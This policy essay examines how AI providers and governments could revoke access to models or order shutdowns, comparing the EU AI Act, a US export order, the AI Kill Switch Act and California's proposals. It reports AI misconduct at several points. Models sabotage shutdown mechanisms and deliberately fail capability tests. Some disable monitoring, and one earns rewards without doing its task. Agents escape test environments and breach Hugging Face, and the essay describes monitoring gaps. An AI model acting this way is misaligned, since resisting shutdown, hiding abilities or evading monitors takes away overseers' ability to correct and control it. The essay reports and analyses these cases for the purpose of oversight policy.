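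AI companies have adopted only parts of the plan. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines whether platforms document how they would slow a customer's requests, suspend a customer, retire a model, and close the whole platform in a catastrophe. It finds that four vendors do this partially, and its examples mostly concern ordinary retirement with advance notice. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delaying a model's development or release, but that none provides for halting a model already running. Another company promises to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises that promise for lacking precise triggers.

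Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also provides the closest thing to a test of whether people stop harmful AI systems when they can. He had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. In 972 (80%) of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system, so it kept running or the harm ran its course. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal authority to intervene (506) or the technology to do so was lacking (126).

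Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a mechanism built into the system. Another 34 were cut-offs by a provider, the category closest to revocation. The remaining 175 came from courts, government agencies, or private companies withdrawing systems.

The database misses dangers that people averted without publicity. Many of its cases also involve deepfakes or biased scoring systems, where there may have been no API access to withdraw. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a provider's shutdown would work, but they suggest that people often don't stop a system when they could.

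### A customer misuses a sound model

Revocation works best against misuse by a single customer, because the provider can remove the threat by cutting off that customer. The provider can look for suspicious patterns in the account's requests, although in the cases of state propaganda the first lead often came from another company. Confirming a suspicion may take much longer than acting on it, since a criminal and a student can send the same request. Once the suspicion is confirmed, the decision is easy, and the provider's servers can refuse the customer's next message.

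A customer whose access is revoked keeps every answer already received and can open another account or switch to another model. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Closing that person's account contains the danger only if the design has not already circulated.

Revocation is harder to use when the provider cannot tell which users are responsible. In another of the paper's invented cases, a company raises the number of requests its customers may send each hour, and users discover that this makes autonomous agents practical. Some use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It takes several months to find the culprits and add safeguards before it raises the limit again. Nearly every customer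 is slowed down during that time, but nobody loses access to the model entirely.

Withdrawing a model over misuse makes sense mainly if the model gives criminals help they can't get elsewhere. According to Anthropic's own tests in June, weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If that is typical, a shutdown would mostly send criminals to another supplier, and honest customers would lose service.

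### Someone finds a flaw in the model

Testing before release can't catch every flaw, partly because people keep finding new ways to use a model, such as connecting it to other software or letting it work through long tasks alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these methods can extend a model's abilities after its developer has finished assessing it. A flaw may be a way around the model's safeguards or a fault that appears only in certain products. Outsiders may find it before the developer does, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5.

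To confirm a flaw, a provider has to establish how far it extends as well as whether it exists. In June, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about whether the Amazon finding pointed to a small gap or a serious one. O'Brien and colleagues want providers to settle such questions in advance by deciding what they will do if a given threshold is met. In their example, the threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a new pathogen. The provider then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available to a list of safety-critical users, and moves everyone else to the previous model.

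A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, which interrupt customers, and staff who see many of them may start to assume the next one is false too. A threshold that is too high may not trigger in a real emergency. The paper suggests a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

Switching a model off is much quicker than repairing it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours but took weeks to bring it back. If the flaw affects one recognisable kind of request, the provider may be able to block those requests and keep the model running for everything else. Otherwise it has to either leave a dangerous model running or shut it off completely while it works on the repair.

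Neither choice corrects the answers customers have already used. Other models may share the flaw, including competitors' models built in a similar way, so O'Brien and colleagues propose that the provider warn other companies and regulators.

### The model acts against its operators

A model that acts against its operators may hide the evidence they need to detect this. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities or disabled the monitoring meant to catch them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, which staff were using internally. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access.

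Monitoring has gaps too. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

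OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a serious security breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule favours stopping when the evidence is unclear, which is easier to accept for a research run than for a product with millions of users.

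Under this rule, an agent could still have about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that detection and intervention must be faster than the system they are meant to stop. An hour would be too slow if the agent could do serious damage in minutes, so a provider would need automatic limits on what the agent could reach before the pause.

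The model might also resist being shut down. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a task that a shutdown mechanism could interrupt. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when the researchers moved this instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages.

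These results matter less for revocation than they first seem to. A model produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions such as sending an email. Perez argues that whoever controls the program can stop it by ordinary means, such as cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection. Revocation also works when the provider doesn't control the program, because the provider's server stops answering and the agent gets no next step. The agent could prevent this only if it had broken into the systems that control the server or moved to a copy of the model elsewhere.

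Among his 1,213 incidents, Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was a chatbot that kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' attempts to correct it. But at least half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when agents were much less common, so the count is a poor guide to what current models might do.

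Stopping the model does not cancel the instructions it has already issued. The program that receives them may still carry them out, and it may try another tool if somebody cuts one off. In a scenario Perez describes, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to return to full capacity.

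*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides the response into containment and threat neutralisation. Containment cuts the system off from the infrastructure it needs, so that it can't operate freely even if it survives. Neutralisation deals with what remains before recovery begins. The framework reserves both steps for cases where people can regain control, even if that requires great sacrifices. If they can't, it recommends making society more resilient to the damage. A provider would be in that position if the model had copied itself to computers that nobody could find or switch off. O'Brien and colleagues treated such copying as hypothetical in 2023.

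### Why closing accounts would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

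Revoking customers' access could not have stopped these agents, because OpenAI was running them itself. The test could have continued even if OpenAI had cancelled every API key and withdrawn every model from sale.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents by ending its test, but it did not know that the test was the source of the attack. At the time, its monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test or training run in which models used tools. The victim's defences ended the attack before OpenAI had identified it.

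Anthropic and Meta also reported agents escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests it ran. A tester has to stop such a test directly, because revoking customers' access would not end it.

If a customer had run the same agents through the API, OpenAI could have closed that account, but only after someone had traced the attack to it.

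### What the laboratories paused

After the breach, OpenAI paused inference (running a trained model to produce answers) in its research clusters wherever the model could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. The table lists this and other pauses that the laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026.

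| Company and time | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by 20 July | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had missed |
| OpenAI, July | Research inference that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI, by 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run | The breach and a new model's possible hacking abilities |
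| Anthropic, February and April, disclosed 31 August | Part of one model's training, which it reversed; later, the use of some training environments | In February, the model was earning rewards without doing the task properly |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal inference of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |

OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for good results, was still on hold when the company described the August pauses. Work on Astra, the new model in the table, continued in isolated test environments while OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter controls. By December, Astra was part of OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX, so the concern had delayed the model but not kept it off the market.

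The September pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. Pausing a model still leaves other people to deal with its earlier actions, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

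As far as the companies have disclosed, none of these pauses took a released model away from customers. This is partly because the incidents happened in research environments, where stopping research was the right remedy. Stopping research was also easier, since delaying a training run does not break anyone's product. The pauses therefore show that a laboratory will interrupt its own work, but not that it would cut off paying customers on similar evidence.

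Pausing research is still expensive. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that a cautious company might lose customers to a less cautious one, and this pressure would be greater for a company withdrawing a product already on sale.

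### How much would a shutdown stop in a day?

In this example with invented numbers, a provider decides to withdraw a model from all users. It serves 70% of the model's traffic directly and needs 1.5 hours to stop it. Cloud resellers serve another 25% and need 12 hours. The remaining 5% runs on copies that neither the provider nor the resellers can shut down.

If requests arrive evenly through the day, the share that each route still serves in the first 24 hours is:

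route's share of traffic × hours until it stops ÷ 24

| Invented route | Share of traffic | Time until it stops | Still served, as a share of a normal day's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | 70% | 1.5 hours | 4.4% |
| Cloud resellers | 25% | 12 hours | 12.5% |
| Copies beyond reach | 5% | Never | 5.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 21.9% |

About 22% of a normal day's requests still get an answer after revocation. More than half of these go through resellers, although resellers handle only a quarter of the traffic. If the provider halved its own stopping time to 45 minutes, the share answered would fall only to about 20%. If the resellers stopped as quickly as the provider, it would fall to about 11%.

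Resellers can act quickly, as AWS did with Fable 5 in June, but a provider can't assume they will act as fast when their own customers have used a model for a year. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to require partners who hold a model's weights to comply with decisions to restrict it.

The time spent deciding matters more than either route. If the provider takes six hours to confirm the danger and keeps the model running meanwhile, the model serves about 46% of a normal day's requests in the 24 hours after the first alarm. After that, only the copies the provider can't reach keep running, and they serve 5% of a normal day's requests each day. Over 30 days, these copies serve most of the model's requests, equivalent to about 1.5 normal days.

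The calculation gives the share of requests stopped, which can differ from the share of harm prevented. If the danger is a fault that affects all customers alike, stopping 78% of requests on the first day probably prevents most of that day's harm. But revocation does not affect a criminal who has obtained one of the unreachable copies, and an agent that has already been running for hours may need only one more request to finish its task.

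### Does wider use weaken the brake?

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

As more people use an AI model, evidence of its dangers grows, because they find faults, combine it with other software and try to abuse it. Withdrawing the model also becomes more disruptive, because more products would fail without it. A provider may therefore have the best evidence when it is least willing to act on it.

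O'Brien and colleagues also expected dependence to worsen as more people adopted models and used them for more sensitive work. They wrote that customers, shareholders and perhaps regulators would then discourage providers from intervening. Their examples of easy shutdowns were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's Galactica, which lasted three days. Few products depended on either, and the same was probably true of Fable 5 in June.

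Some evidence of danger arrives before a model is widely used, as when OpenAI identified Astra's possible hacking abilities before release. Providers also replace their models so often that use of any one model doesn't deepen indefinitely. A firm that has to move to a new model about once a year has some practice at switching, though it may still depend on the same provider.

Wider use reduces a provider's willingness to stop a model more than its ability to do so. A provider can cut off a million customers on its own servers as easily as one. Stopping the model becomes harder if growth adds resellers or copies outside the provider's control, because someone must act at each of them. Otherwise, the provider's main problem is the damage the shutdown would do.

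*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that nobody should deploy a model in a way that creates dependencies preventing its safe shutdown. It adds that if such dependencies appear anyway, the operator must restore the ability to stop the model before the model takes further actions that affect safety. These rules would resolve the dilemma if companies could follow them. But a provider doesn't see what a hospital or a power company does with the model's answers, so it may not know that a dangerous dependency exists.

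A provider can reduce the damage by stopping only part of the service. If an agent acts against its operators, the provider could remove its tools, as OpenAI did in its research clusters. A travel assistant, for example, could still answer questions but could no longer change bookings. This would disable many products built around agents but leave simpler ones working. Removing tools would not help if the model's answers were dangerous, and the provider would need to know which ability was causing the harm.

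Moving customers to a safer fallback model limits the damage further, as it did for the developers who lost Fable 5, but the fallback must not share the fault. In the invented case of the model that hacked its own service, the company won't restore any earlier version until it has checked each one for the same behaviour. That check could take longer than customers can wait, and a provider whose models all descend from one another might have no safe substitute of its own.

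Rehearsal can shorten the time it takes to decide on revocation. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular simulations for AI companies, computing providers and government agencies, so that staff remember the emergency procedures and the lessons of earlier close calls. It notes separately that companies have revoked access before, in comparatively minor incidents. Staff who have practised would know whom to call at a cloud company and who may decide when the chief executive is unavailable. A provider could also briefly switch off a model for customers who agreed to take part, to find out which products have no working fallback.

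Evidence from outside AI suggests that knowing about a way to stop something makes people more likely to use it but doesn't guarantee that they will. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders in a Boston-area station passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died. After a publicity campaign, the same escalator trapped another person in July, and someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Pilots are trained and ordered to abandon unstable landing approaches, but they do so in only about 3% of cases. Pilots are more like a provider's staff than the riders are, because stopping has drawbacks for pilots and continuing usually turns out well.

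Exempting critical services, such as emergency services, would remove one of the strongest reasons to delay, so a provider might be more willing to withdraw the model from everyone else. In the coverage example, exempting 3% of traffic on the provider's own service would raise the share of requests still served from about 22% to 25% on the first day, and from 5% to 8% on each later day. That increase would matter little if the danger comes from criminals who are not on the exempt list.

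Exempting critical customers from a shutdown is a much worse trade-off when the model itself is at fault, because the services where a wrong answer could kill someone would be the ones still using it. In a hypothetical hacking case from O'Brien and colleagues, exempt customers keep getting wrong answers to about 15% of their requests until the security team shuts the model down completely. In another of their cases, the provider refuses any exemption because attackers might break into the exempt accounts.

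O'Brien and colleagues would therefore also require critical customers to prepare a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. An exemption could then last only until the fallback took over. An ambulance service might need an hour to bring in more staff to answer calls, if it still employed people who could do the work without the model.

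## Who can order a provider to shut a model down?

Governments have looked for ways to force providers to shut models down, because a provider may be unwilling to cut off paying customers or may not accept that its model is dangerous. By early December 2026, the European Union had a written power to remove a model from its market. The United States had used an export order to take two models off the market, and emergency shutdown powers had been proposed in Congress and in California.

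People usually call such a power a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. A refinery's system might react to a pressure reading, but with AI somebody has to judge whether the evidence is bad enough to justify a shutdown. Each of these schemes gives that judgment to different officials.

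### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

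The Act defines a withdrawal as stopping a product from reaching more customers, and a recall as taking it back from existing customers or disabling it. The difference hardly matters for a model behind an API, because a provider that stops answering requests does both at once.

The Commission normally starts by questioning the provider. It can demand documents under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, test the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before asking for stronger measures. Article 93 sets no deadline for these steps, so the procedure suits a slow compliance dispute better than an emergency.

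On 29 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. One set concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 11 September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. It had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to the German report *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

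There is no public sign that the European Commission has ordered a provider to take a model off the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use the full range of measures, up to removing models from the market.

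The Commission has reasons to be cautious about ordering a withdrawal. Most of the incidents happened in companies' own tests, which a withdrawal would not have stopped. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could have intervened in those tests. And a withdrawal would anger the US government. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

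An EU order would be easier to obey than the American order of June 2026 because it would apply to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking that region and keep serving everyone else. Some Europeans would presumably get round the block, as users in China do.

Britain has no equivalent power. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that British export law could cover AI but is mainly meant to keep high-risk technology from leaving the country. An MP proposed adding a shutdown power to a bill. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reported in September that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. British customers still lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision made in Washington.

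### What the June order implies about American law

No American statute specifies when officials may shut down an AI model. In June, one department still got a model switched off within an evening by sending the provider an order in a private letter.

The letter restricted only foreign nationals, so a provider that knew every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export law can therefore force a full shutdown only when a provider can't tell foreign nationals from Americans, however dangerous the model is.

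The department's authority is also in doubt, for the reasons Mayer Brown gave about remote access. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, and no court is known to have ruled on them. Another provider that receives such a letter will likewise have to comply at once or risk criminal penalties while it argues, so the department has more power in practice than it has in law.

Alan Rozenshtein made the main criticism of the order in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, within days of the shutdown. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security asset but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use that power or by what standard. In June the government did not publish its evidence or the letter. Anthropic had no hearing, and the customers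 who lost the model had no part in the process.

There was no written standard, though a government can publish one long before any emergency. Officials could argue that a public process would have been slow and might have told attackers where to look for the flaw. That would justify keeping some evidence secret for a time, but it wouldn't explain the lack of a standard.

Cutting off the electricity would not avoid these problems. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the company running the system refused to act, officials' realistic option would be to go to court. They might also have trouble identifying which building to cut off. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres that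 lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. The details here come from a copy dated 13 July that Lieu's office published (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Press accounts of the introduced bill match that copy on thresholds, penalties and testing.

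The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and that, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

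Read literally, the revenue test excludes a model in the year of its release, because it counts revenue from the technology in the previous year. Fable 5, released in June, would have fallen outside the bill until at least January 2027 unless officials counted Anthropic's earlier models as the same technology. The secretary could close this gap by changing the definition.

The test also covers companies that don't make models, if they run a system containing a covered model, offer that model to others, and earn enough from it. A cloud reseller, and perhaps a very successful application maker, could therefore have to maintain its own shutdown mechanism.

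Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the service, disabling one ability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. These closely resemble the measures O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023, and the bill uses their phrase "deployment corrections".

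The power to give orders would begin once the secretary, having consulted the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
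- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four requires harm. The last is very broad, because a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. With millions of people using a model, something like this probably happens every day. The main limit on the secretary would then be the bill's requirement that the response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

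A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and tell its users about the order and how it might affect them. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which an order expires.

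Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model could owe a year's revenue after 25 days of defiance. A company that earned $20 billion a year would make about $55 million a day, so the largest providers could in principle afford to disobey for a while. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

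### Would the bill have covered the incidents of 2026?

All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its faults. Without the exclusion, companies would have less reason to look for dangerous behaviour, since finding it could trigger a shutdown order.

But the Hugging Face breach began in such a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover a similar incident, and notes that OpenAI had not released the model it was testing. A company could argue that the whole episode was structured testing of an unreleased product.

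The government could fairly reply that the bill's testing exclusion doesn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers have left that environment. OpenAI was also using a model from its GPT series alongside the unreleased one, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and lawyers could argue over that phrase for days while the agents kept running. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a tested system affects computers outside the test.

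The bill probably would not have authorised the June order either, because no covered incident had occurred and the Amazon finding came from a test. Officials who feared what a model might do would still have to use other laws. The bill does not amend export law, so the Commerce Department could keep sending private letters without meeting the bill's new duties to consult, report and notify.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. His chances of passing it may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post.

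### California's proposal

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to build a kill switch and undergo outside safety audits, and would have clarified their legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. In 2025 he signed a weaker law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

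Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch, along with other measures. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the change to public alarm about AI agents that had escaped their tests. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later.

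The report recommends letting state officials order an immediate halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate. These details come from UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays coverage by the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

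The developer would have the first duty to act, and the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not. An order would stay in force while the developer appealed, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily.

Large developers would also have to show they can shut their models down. According to the Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in Al Bayan, they would prepare procedures with their cloud suppliers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would regularly test these procedures and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The federal bill requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't require regular rehearsals.

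The Californian procedures include stopping training, so the state might be able to intervene in an incident that starts inside a laboratory. The report also recommends cutting the time allowed for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. The federal bill also allows 15 days. The Hugging Face intrusion ended well within 15 days, so a shutdown power that relied on such reports would often be used too late.

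According to the report, models already running on independent servers would be difficult to disable, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

None of this is law, though legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic welcomed the report's work on independent evaluation, but its published comment did not mention the shutdown power.

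Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors has since proposed a version that keeps stricter state laws. Even the original version, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, does not clearly cover shutdown orders, so California might keep the emergency power but lose the reporting rules it would rely on to know when to act.

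### Who should decide?

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. As evidence of public fear, they cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

The federal bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but a cabinet member may not be the right person to decide. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials of the same administration, but would not need anyone independent to approve the order. An administration that had quarrelled with a provider, as Trump's had with Anthropic before June, could use a real but minor incident against that provider.

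The bill's supporters can answer that the government already has this power in practice and uses it with fewer limits. Under the bill, the secretary would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. This argument is strong for providers whose models the bill covers, but it would be stronger if the bill also stopped the Commerce Department from using export letters for the same purpose.

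Klaassen and Frazier's second question has only a partial answer. An order could require anything from slowing a model to switching it off, which is sensible because emergencies differ. But a customer can't tell from the bill whether an order against a model would also disable an older version, a reseller's copy or a product built on that model.

Their third objection is the most serious for the federal bill, because its definition of lost control could cover everyday misbehaviour. California's standard of compelling evidence and imminent catastrophe is much narrower. But a narrow standard is harder to meet at the start of an emergency, when evidence is least likely to be compelling and a shutdown would do most good. Congress could use a broad test for mild measures, such as disabling one ability, and a strict one for a full shutdown, much as O'Brien and colleagues suggested for providers.

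Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that any government could use such a law in time. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were far more likely to use it in the wrong ways. He also expects companies to do only the minimum the law requires, "as opposed to competing on safety".

Thierer's first objection applies more to the power to order a shutdown than to the duty to be able to carry one out. A company that has built and tested a way to stop its model can use it without waiting for an official. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law now guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. His point weakens the second objection, because a legal minimum can hardly lower standards where companies have made few firm commitments. A supporter quoted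 by Rep. Ted Lieu's office argued that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who can't.

Congress could require providers to be able to shut a model down without giving anyone the power to order a shutdown. That would avoid most of the risk of political misuse, but nobody could then compel a provider that refused. Providers have been willing to pause their own research but have not yet withdrawn a widely used model on their own initiative, so refusal is a realistic possibility.

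California's design, which makes the developer responsible first and the state second, seems the best of these. The provider knows its systems and can act within minutes, while an official would need to be briefed. But the design works only if it is clear when a provider has refused. In June, officials and Anthropic's side disagreed about whether the company had refused. A law could prevent that dispute by requiring a written request with a short deadline before any order.

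### What customers would be told, and who would pay them

The table compares the schemes from the point of view of a business that depends on the model.

| | EU AI Act | US export order, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; no known withdrawal | Lifted on 30 June; could return | In a House committee | Not law |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary | State officials |
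| Who must hear of it | The provider | The provider | The provider, Congress and, where practicable, users | The provider; no duty to customers reported |
| How fast | No deadline in Article 93 | Immediately | As soon as practicable | Immediately |
| During an appeal | Stays in force unless a court suspends it | No appeal process in the order | Stays in force while the secretary reconsiders | Stays in force unless a court suspends it |
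| What is exempt | Military and security uses; most research before release | US citizens in theory; later, trusted partners | Structured testing; non-commercial use; companies below the revenue threshold | No list of exemptions reported |
| Compensation for customers | None in Article 93 | None | None | None reported |

The federal bill is the only one of the four known to give customers a right to be told about an order. They would be told after the secretary had signed it, perhaps when their software had already stopped. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) noted that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. A travel firm that had not tested its fallback would be no better off than a customer who got no notice.

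No scheme clearly protects hospitals or emergency services. The federal bill would have the secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and California would require the least restrictive measure that works. Either provision might lead officials to avoid cutting off an ambulance service, but neither guarantees it.

Customers could expect little compensation from a provider ordered to shut a model down. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI exclude liability for most losses, and a provider that obeys a lawful order does not breach its contract.

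An American customer's claim against the government would probably fail too. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that lost a valuable steel contract because the government had taken its supplier's entire output. The Court reasoned that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A business that lost access to a model through a shutdown order would be in much the same position.

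Lawmakers could choose to compensate customers anyway. Officials would then be more hesitant to order a shutdown because they would have to find the money. That would be welcome in a case like the one in June but dangerous in a real emergency. Full compensation would also reward firms that had not prepared a fallback. Compensating customers only when a court later found an order unjustified would avoid much of this, although small firms might close before the court ruled.
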